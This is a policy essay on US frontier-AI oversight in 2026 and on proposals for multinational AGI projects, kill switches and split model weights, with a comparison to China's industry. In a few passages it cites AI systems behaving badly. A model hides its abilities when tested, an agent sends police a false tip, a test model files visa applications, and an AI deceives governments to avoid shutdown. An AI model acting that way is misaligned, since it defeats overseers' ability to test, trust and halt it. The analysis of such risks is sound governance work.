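The accord copies the checks that listed companies have on their finances, but not the law that makes people take those checks seriously. A listed company has internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. It pays the outside firm itself, which seems to be the same weakness as in the accord. But American law requires the audit, executives can go to prison for certifying false accounts, and a separate public board has inspected the accounting firms since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

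Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord may have slightly more legal force than its wording suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promises an independent audit and never holds one might give the Commission a case, if it chose to bring one.

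### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He was previously a corporate lawyer, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants, according to the Hindustan Times. Trump said the group would also consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

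The group's main task is to advise. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* makes clear that it won't work as a research laboratory, and press accounts of its founding mention neither a budget of its own nor a power to give companies orders. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its report, due in mid-February 2027. The report will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. Trump's science advisers will write a separate study, which includes a part on "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

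The leaders didn't discuss new laws or rules at that first meeting, but they had already warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael will build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. The charter reportedly also calls for the group to consider whether the law should require such reports.

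A duty to report could do more for safety than anything in the accord, because it would give people outside the company information the company might prefer to keep private. But it would work only if companies believed reporting made them safer too. In June, officials learned of a modest jailbreak and shut down Anthropic's best products the same week. Michael's memo against the company won't reassure its lawyers either. If a safety engineer finds something ambiguous, the legal department might well say it doesn't count as an incident. American aviation dealt with a similar problem by having NASA, not the aviation regulator, collect pilots' confidential reports of mistakes, and by giving pilots who report honest errors some protection from punishment.

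Clayton has pointed to risk management under the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples, and expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue. His comments don't suggest that he wants to run the industry. He may let companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The best-known American example is FINRA, which writes rules for stockbrokers and can expel them from the business. It has these powers because federal law requires most brokers to join it and the SEC approves its rules. Without such a law, a developer could keep training models after an AI body expelled it.

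Clayton also told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but someone who believes this will find it hard to recommend a long delay. His office also creates pressure for secrecy. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had wanted a bigger role in evaluating advanced models. These agencies have the expertise to assess hacking and espionage, but they are also likely to classify what they find.

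Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a durable strategy and congressional authorization. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, wondered whether it would produce protections or only publicity.

The Justice Department created its own task force in October and announced it on November 5. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI, with a focus on foreign agents, criminal organizations and fraud. It replaces an AI task force from January, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation and before they bring charges. National Law Review points out that this will tend to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another office to lobby, though it isn't a formal approval requirement. Officials in Washington could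 also get involved when a federal prosecutor in California investigates an AI company.

### The testing centre stops publishing

The federal government already had an office for testing AI models, which the Biden administration set up in the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Garance Burke reported in the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 8, 2026) that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told her that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. They spoke anonymously to protect the people still working there, and the White House didn't answer her specific questions.

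The centre was weak before this happened. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of the centre's parent institute has been running it in addition to the institute. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports on models had suddenly stopped. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

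Its job was also getting harder because companies increasingly sell agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of one that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made on the way. Burke mentions another case, in which an agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. To test for behaviour like this, evaluators have to look through the whole record of an agent's actions, which takes more people than checking only the outcome.

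Defenders of the new arrangement argue that a small, neglected office could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. That is possible, and a direct line to the White House would help get a quick response if a test turned up something alarming. But officials can have a direct line and still publish. Without publication, researchers can't check the centre's methods, and Congress can't tell whether the president heard a warning and ignored it. Staff who know the White House will see their findings first may also soften them without being asked.

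No developer closed or merged during these months, but outsiders lost one of their few independent sources of information about frontier models. The company-paid auditors in the accord don't fully replace that source.

### Central control or self-regulation

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees a move towards executive power. He thinks the appointments of Clayton and Michael show that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. The June shutdown and the chain of command both support his view. The NSA director, the leaders of the Force and, informally, the testing centre's staff all ultimately report to the White House.

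Several facts support the view that the arrangement is mainly self-regulation. The administration dropped mandatory reviews from its plans and then disclaimed them in the June order. The accord has no enforcement, and its drafters left the choice of auditors open. A government that wanted to run the industry would probably spend more than $10 million a year on finding out what the industry's models do.

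Both descriptions are accurate because they apply to different decisions. Companies face few rules and decide nearly everything about how they train, test and release models. Officials rarely intervene, but when they do, they can act suddenly, without published criteria and with severe consequences. The government's tools resemble those of soft nationalization, but it has used them too irregularly to be said to direct frontier AI.

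Suppose a developer discovers that a new model performs badly on purpose when it detects that it is being tested. The NSA's tests wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and a model that hides its abilities might benefit from scoring low on them. Under the accord, the company's internal team, its auditor and its board committee should all hear of the problem. Michael's system might receive a report if the company classifies the finding under "other issues". CAISSI could confirm the result but might not publish it. Five other companies may be training models with the same flaw, and they would learn of it only if the first company or an official chose to tell them.

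Because the companies did not merge, the number of independent frontier developers stayed the same, and someone at another company could still find a flaw on their own. Developers can formally refuse to join the voluntary schemes, but they can't refuse an export control directive, and Anthropic, which had taken the Pentagon to court in March, chose to negotiate in June. Outside inspection got worse, and the public now learns less about frontier models from government sources than it did in 2025, although the White House knows more.

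These measures are unusually easy to undo. Trump or a successor can revoke the executive orders in a day, the companies can leave the accord, and the developers would still have their staff, computers and model weights. Protections can disappear just as quickly. No law requires the centre to publish its safety findings, so a president could keep one secret without repealing any law.

Congress could change that by writing into law the accord's audits and a duty to report incidents to an office that the president can't easily silence. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration, but Trump could veto any bill they pass. Such a law would give the federal government more authority over AI companies, but it would also make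 that authority less arbitrary, which gives people who fear central control a reason to support it.

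## Proposals for one project run by several democracies

Even if Congress passed a law, only American institutions would be able to check American AI. Some researchers want several democracies to build AGI together in one project and share control of it. Allied governments might refuse things that an American president's own officials would accept. But if all the governments rely on the same engineers and tests, they could all make the same mistake.

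### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group. He also posted it to a forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and do it more cheaply. He wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on building AGI, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants no single country to control the result.

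The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but it could join only as an ordinary investor, because China might otherwise refuse to take part later.

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. All countries "in good standing" would share 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

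Members would need the project's approval to train any other model using more than 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the computing behind GPT-4. They would also have to let inspectors verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its models and a share of its profits if they kept to the limit, and would lose all AI-related trade with members if they didn't. Several companies might work on the project, but if developers are counted by who gives the orders, there would be only one.

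MacAskill presents the proposal tentatively and says its specifics are almost certainly wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks self-improving AI may advance less explosively than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly, whose main benefit is extra time.

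### When the United States could act alone

In 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat, a consortium to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that estimates of each member's international telephone traffic determined its share of the votes. Under the treaty text from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1966), members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions, and a member with a quota of at least 1.5 percent got its own seat on the governing committee.

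The United States made the most calls, so it began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. It could therefore block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States needed the support of at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days.

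MacAskill's plan uses a similar rule. A simple majority settles most questions, while major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Suppose, with invented shares, that the United States has 55 percent of the votes, Britain 15, Japan 12, Germany 10 and Canada 8. A major decision would then need the consent of at least four of the five founders, with two-thirds of the votes between them.

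| Who agrees | Votes | Ordinary decision | Two-thirds of votes | Four of five founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 55 | Passes | No | No |
| United States and Germany | 65 | Passes | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 70 | Passes | Yes | No |
| United States, Japan, Germany and Canada | 85 | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| All four allies without the United States | 45 | Fails | No | Yes |

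If only votes counted, Washington would need just one ally to pass a decision, and could choose whichever of Britain and Japan was easier to persuade. The founders' rule lets any two allies block a major decision. But the four allies together can't pass anything without Washington, including an order to pause.

MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the founders' rule, which matters even more with his real figures. The treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. If companies bought all 23 percent of the equity that is for sale, countries would hold the other 77 percent. Companies can't vote, so the United States' 52 percent of the equity would give it 67.5 percent of the votes, enough to make every major decision alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. Counting the two-thirds against all the equity would prevent this, as would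 restoring the founders' rule.

The list of major decisions covers which company does the work, what limits to place on the AI's aims, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not when to start or stop a training run. The United States could decide that by simple majority, within whatever safety policy the members had agreed. The list does include enforcing the project's agreements, but the United States could veto enforcement against itself.

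American control of Intelsat was temporary, as its members had expected. A permanent agreement that capped the American vote at 40 percent took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*. MacAskill also proposes starting with an interim treaty and replacing it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. America's allies could wait for more influence over satellites without much risk, but the most dangerous decisions about AGI might come during the interim years, when the allies would have the least influence.

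### Split weights and kill switches

Votes restrain the United States only while it obeys them, so Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Cryptographers know how to do this with the key. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Someone can therefore hide a number, such as the key, as the place where a line crosses an axis, and give several people one point each on the line. Any two of them can work out the number together, but one person alone learns nothing about it. With a curve that takes six points to determine, and one point for each of nine founders, any six founders could recover the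 key.

This protects weights in storage, but the chips need the weights in usable form while a model is training or running, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. Special hardware might prevent that, though MacAskill proposes the split only "if technically feasible".

The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this. A milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, gives each founder a fixed fraction of the chips and the ability to destroy its own. If each country's chips were on its own territory, the other eight countries could together destroy half the project, and the United States could continue with the rest.

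These devices are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but the switches could also help against misaligned AI. If any one of nine leaders can halt the computers, an AI trying to avoid shutdown has to deceive or disable all nine. However, one bribed or frightened government can also stop everybody's work. And a leader such as the Dutch prime minister would need to know that something was wrong before he could use his switch for safety. The draft treaty promises extensive testing but doesn't give members their own inspectors, so he might get his information from the same contractor as the American president.

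### An allied partnership led by Washington

Allies would have less formal power under a plan by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, published online in July 2025), Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and allies help pay for, with more access for those who contribute more.

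He compares private, national and allied projects on legitimacy, security against theft, safety, feasibility, and how well each would avoid harmful racing, conflict and misuse. He ranks the allied project first on five of these seven criteria, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He ranks the national project last on avoiding racing, conflict and misuse. These rankings are his own judgments, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

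Belfield's case against a purely national project begins with cost and supplies. The Netherlands makes machines that the chip industry can't replace, Taiwan makes the chips, and Britain and Canada have many of the researchers. If the United States shut these countries out, they might withhold what they have or start a rival project, though Belfield thinks this threat is limited because East Asian allies depend on American protection. He also argues that a joint project is harder to keep secret, and that a rival would worry less about a surprise attack if the attacker first had to persuade several governments and companies. Finally, he thinks allied involvement would force people to share and discuss evidence, whereas a national project might simply pass orders down.

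This last argument is weaker than Belfield's ranking suggests, because he expects the US government to consult the allies and then decide without giving them a vote. He says they could still object or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". But the computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies, and a country that left would presumably lose access to the latest model. The Netherlands could refuse to deliver more chipmaking machines, but that would disrupt production of next year's chips without stopping a training run on this year's.

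The threat to leave therefore gives partners the most leverage before the project has what it needs. This is one reason to favor Belfield's gradual approach, in which the partners would start with one pilot cluster and absorb private and national projects only if the first stages went well. Until then, the project would add one independent developer to those that already exist. Allies could make their funding for each stage depend on what they learned from the previous one.

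The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models shut out all foreigners, including British and Canadian citizens, which suggests how Washington might treat its allies when it is under pressure. A treaty might have given allied governments grounds to object, but US officials would need a strong reason to consult them first, because they can cut off every ally in one evening.

### CERN for AI and what Europe has funded

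European proposals usually follow the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. Belfield thinks the comparison fails because CERN, unlike a frontier AI project, doesn't need to stop rivals from stealing its discoveries. He notes that in 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired plan worth €100 billion over five to seven years.

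By December 2026 the European Union had no single project of that size. Its largest scheme pays for computers. In July the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The planned €30 billion consists of €5 billion from the EU budget, €5 billion from member states and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to a Ukrainian report that relays Reuters (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Євросоюз виділяє 10 млрд євро на створення семи потужних AI-гігафабрик*). The Commission expects to name the winners in early 2027. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion had actually been committed and that the chips would still be American.

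The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on December 2. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that it should bring together more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners pledged €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. A consortium of states will own its non-profit laboratory. The laboratory will hire researchers and choose projects, such as models that predict how a physical scene will change. It should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

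The seven governments are considering giving the laboratory 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If the chips were similar to Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they would perform roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Training one model with the whole year's allowance would use about a seventh of the operations that Forethought's treaty would allow without permission.

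Two other schemes are even looser. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that companies and foundations are pledging models, computing and training for scientists, and that the French developer Mistral is joining CERN, the physics laboratory, to build a large physics model. WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants a €50 billion fund to invest in AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies, but in November this was only a target.

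None of this merges Europe's developers or stops private companies from training their own models. If the new laboratory succeeds, Europe will have one more developer. A member state that lost confidence in the laboratory could probably withhold its chip time, which gives it a small but real way to refuse. The founders say they favour open science, but they haven't settled who may use the laboratory's model weights. The European schemes currently have little bearing on exposure because they're too small to build the systems that would cause it.

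### Private companies with foreign shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to spread control without a joint state project. Private companies would build AGI, people and governments all over the world could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the existing industry already roughly resembles this model. He takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several.

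Bostrom describes the arrangement as a kind of dual veto. The company can decline to build something and the government can forbid it, so a dangerous project needs both to go along, while a state-run project needs only the state. Anthropic used the company's veto against the Pentagon in 2026, and the government used its own against Anthropic that June. The government's veto is the weaker one because a company can usually go ahead until officials notice a reason to stop it. Bostrom also expects that fast progress might require government representatives inside the company, or even a formal partnership. Working more closely would make each side less likely to refuse the other.

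Owning shares would not guarantee foreign shareholders much control over the company. Bostrom imagines that a country might own up to perhaps 20 percent of it, but that some shares would carry more votes than others. In his example, an ordinary share has one vote and the most powerful kind has a thousand. He would like votes to be widely spread, as well as ownership, but his model doesn't guarantee it. As with public stakes, a delay for safety would also cost the shareholders money.

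He argues that this would still be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. On a scale from 0 (everyone has an equal amount) to 1 (one person has everything), he puts world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 and a purely American project at 0.96. The comparison mainly shows how few people own shares.

The company would hold the weights, and could keep copies and data centres abroad to make seizure harder. If the United States broke its promises, other governments could go to court, restrict the company's business at home or, as a last resort, seize the computers on their territory. Bostrom also suggests a shared kill switch, in which several countries would each hold a key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and at least four messages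 were required, any six countries could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but no single country could.

This prevents one government from halting everything, but it is designed for property disputes. Six cabinets might agree within weeks that the US government had cheated their investors, but they would find it much harder to agree within hours that a model was deceiving its testers.

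### Speed, bureaucracy and security

Bostrom doubts that states could agree on a joint project in time, or that it could keep up with private companies. Intelsat is the best evidence that states could agree in time. Its members signed their agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that led to it, and the United States had consulted no other country before passing that law. Negotiations were easier because few parties took part, the Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and everyone left the hardest questions for later. But the Europeans also had little bargaining power, and Forethought acknowledges that today's allies might hold out longer for a better deal because of their control over the chip supply.

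Bureaucracy could make a multinational project less safe as well as slower. Forethought lists incompetence that leads to an AI takeover among the possible drawbacks of such a project. A committee might take a month to approve an urgent fix. The plan addresses this by hiring companies to do the technical work and letting the United States settle ordinary questions alone. That would probably make the project faster, but it would exclude the allies from most decisions. Belfield admits that his own model, the F-35, is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

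Security is an even harder problem for a joint project. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Bostrom adds that theft would be difficult to prevent with staff from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. Belfield replies that the United States already shares its most sensitive intelligence with a few allies, and could keep the computers on its own soil and run their security itself.

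This answers the objection about spies fairly well, but it takes away most of the allies' power over the project, because whoever guards the building decides which inspectors get in and who can reach the switch. Forethought's plan leaves the allies more physical control but gives thieves and saboteurs more sites to attack.

Belfield also warns that secrecy prevents people from checking one another's facts, as when American officials in the Cold War feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. He suggests protection for whistleblowers and strong oversight by Congress and the courts. These American safeguards would help, but a British or Dutch parliament would have no part in them. An ally that wanted to judge the project's safety for itself would need a permanent team of its own experts at the American site, with the right to test every model and report home. The ally would have to bargain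 for this early, while the project still needed its chips or machines.

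## China as the autocratic comparison: many developers under one party

In 2026, China had more companies building competitive general-purpose models than the United States did, although the American and allied proposals mostly treat China as one competitor with one plan. All of these companies worked under a single party, the Communist Party, which also leads the courts, the press and the regulators.

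### A crowded industry

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that dozens of Chinese companies have competitive models, while the American frontier is mainly a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) came out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, asks American readers to imagine Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash releasing their own models.

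These companies compete hard with each other. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, the former CIA analyst David Lin (2026) recounts how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and how Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. More than thirty provincial governments finance their own favourites, and Anhui province's plan openly gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing. In 2025 Beijing began a campaign to make companies in several industries, including AI, compete on quality instead of price, which suggests that it had not been directing the AI companies all along.

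Few of these developers work at the frontier. In November 2026 the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a widely used index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Estimates of the Chinese lag ranged from three to nine months. The developers may also be less independent than their number suggests. Lin accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers extracted from American models, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on this. Models trained on the same American answers may share the same blind spots, which would make a second Chinese developer less likely to notice what the first one missed.

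### Founders, state funds and chips

The state owns less of these companies than outsiders might expect. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the shareholders of five independent developers through Chinese corporate filings. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6 percent of its Chinese operating company, and Moonshot's founder held 51.8 percent of his. At MiniMax, the founder's vehicles had under a quarter of the shares but kept control through extra votes. Tencent, which builds its own models, had invested in all five.

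The Chinese state often invests in AI developers indirectly. None of Moonshot's thirteen direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen traced the investors behind the funds on that list and found eighteen government bodies that together held 18.1 percent of the company. The largest was the national pension fund. These bodies invested through different funds, so they don't necessarily act together, and some may not even know how their money is being used.

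The Chinese state holds a tiny stake in DeepSeek, on better terms than other investors received. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June 2026, The Information reported. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and wait five years before selling, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, which carried a Reuters account that Reuters could not verify. Only China's national AI investment fund was exempt from these terms. It had planned to lead the round but invested only $150 million, TechCentral.ie reports. WireScreen puts the fund's stake at 0.28 percent, too small to outvote Liang.

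Beijing has better means of influence than owning shares. The research institute MERICS (2025) found that the state gives its heaviest support to chips and leaves much of the software to big technology companies. Developers are also short of chips. Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, argue that state control of advanced computing leads private companies to adopt the party's goals before anyone orders them to. Lin thinks DeepSeek turned to state-backed investors mainly because they could offer computing power. If so, American export controls have probably strengthened Beijing's hold on Chinese developers, since a company that could buy all the chips it wanted would need the state less. Beijing adds to the shortage by stopping companies from buying some American chips that Washington would let them have.

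The state is also trying to pool data and inventions. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in October 2026 it founded a state-owned company, National Data Group, to combine national data and share it across industries and regions, but had not yet disclosed who would get access or how. Under a 2025 plan, companies that join major state projects must contribute some of their intellectual property to national pools, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s New National System*. A developer can avoid this by staying out of the projects, but it may then miss out on the computing and money that come with them.

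The Chinese Communist Party has its own organizations inside private companies. Kai von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier, cites official figures of 1.6 million party cells in private firms by 2023, and expert estimates that nearly every technology company has one. The cells check that the company obeys regulations, teach ideology and watch for disloyalty, and some help steer executives' decisions. It is unknown how often cells overrule founders. Only seven of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a 2025 list used by WireScreen were party members, and most of those seven were officials or laboratory directors, but founders can know what the party wants without being members.

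### Is there a Chinese Manhattan Project?

In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson argues that AGI is a top priority in the party's increasingly centralized technology planning. He starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which named general AI as a research subject. In 2020, the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. The city's 2023 measures called for pooling computing power across several clouds, and other local governments ran contests and offered subsidies. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to seize the advantage in AI, and that August the central government set targets for using AI throughout the economy.

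This is good evidence that officials at many levels want general AI and pay for research on it. It's weak evidence for a single project, since Anhui's contest drew more than 300 teams. Translation is also a problem because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian thinks readers could safely assume the weaker meaning in 2017 but no longer can. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI separately from general-purpose models. However, it tells researchers to "explore pathways" towards AGI, which is a much smaller commitment than funding a race, and its executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

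The nearest thing to a state AGI programme is in Wuhan. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes a project there involving the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local high-tech zone. It tests embodied AI, which learns by acting in an environment instead of only from text, as another route to AGI, and its backers plan to extend it nationwide. CSET's *China’s Embodied AI* finds that national and local policies support this approach, and that several provinces have large centres linked to universities and companies. These centres exist alongside the private developers and haven't absorbed them.

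Most of the other evidence suggests that China isn't pursuing a single AGI project. The Wire China found "no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type Project for AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choice of goals other than AGI to their constraints and Beijing's policy. Kyle Chan also told Congress that China is pursuing a different approach, while acknowledging that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress in 2024 to race for AGI, but in *Two Loops* (2026) its staff worry instead about cheap open models spreading through Chinese factories and producing industrial data that American companies can't get.

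None of this rules out a secret project, and the Manhattan Project was hidden even from Congress. But an AGI effort of that size would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which China doesn't have, and many researchers whose absence from AI companies would attract attention. Judging by the public evidence, China probably had no single national project in 2026, and Qian's description of AGI research as a "bottom-up movement" seems more accurate than Johnson's.

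Qian also explains why the wording of official plans can lead readers to underestimate or overestimate China's AI progress. In February 2026, MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regarded as purely commercial, claimed that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai claimed that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days and learned from its own work in a "self-evolving closed loop". Neither mentioned "recursive self-improvement", the term American laboratories use for AI that improves itself without human help. In a later essay, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns that Americans also make the opposite mistake of treating Beijing's stated ambitions as things it has already achieved.

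Direct Chinese replies to the American proposals for an AI Manhattan Project are hard to find, and the nearest statements concern AGI in general. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, thinks that getting useful AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has similarly contrasted China's practical problems with an American interest in philosophical questions. They may well believe this, though the view also suits a country short of chips. Neither statement shows what China's leadership would do if the US government merged American AI laboratories.

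### What a company can refuse

Chinese developers do sometimes get their way. Lin notes that regulators softened their 2023 proposals for generative AI under pressure from industry. Companies also seem to have some choice in how strictly they apply censorship. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that Z.ai's and Moonshot's models discussed human rights in China more readily than Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, and hypothesizes that company culture explains more of the difference than the regulator does. This freedom may last only until a company grows large enough to matter.

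Chinese companies risk punishment if they openly defy the government. In 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Within about a month the authorities had cancelled the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and they later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. Anthropic also faced punishment after criticizing the US government, but it sued, and a federal judge blocked much of the punishment within weeks. A Chinese company can challenge an ordinary fine in court, but if the leadership regards the matter as national security, a judge who sided with the company would be ruling against the party that controls his career.

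It has also become harder for AI companies and researchers to leave China. In December 2025, Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, for $2 billion. Four months later, Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the deal, the first time Beijing had reversed a completed acquisition through its review of foreign investment. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were collecting researchers' passports, a practice that had begun at DeepSeek. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but published rules that took effect on July 1 also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute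 of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

An American engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can resign and take a job in London, while a Chinese engineer in the same position may need the state's permission to leave the country. Beijing probably wants such controls to protect its technology, but they could also silence people who worry about safety.

Much less is known about the army's access to these companies' models. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to WireScreen. The listing is an American judgment and doesn't show which models the army uses or on what terms. Lin thinks China's policy of joining civilian and military technology affects some companies deeply and others barely at all. A 2017 law requires every organization to support state intelligence work, which would make a refusal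 like Anthropic's risky. Developers of open-weight models may have no chance to refuse, because the army can download the models like anyone else. A Chinese company may have quietly resisted a military request, but outsiders have no court records that would show it.

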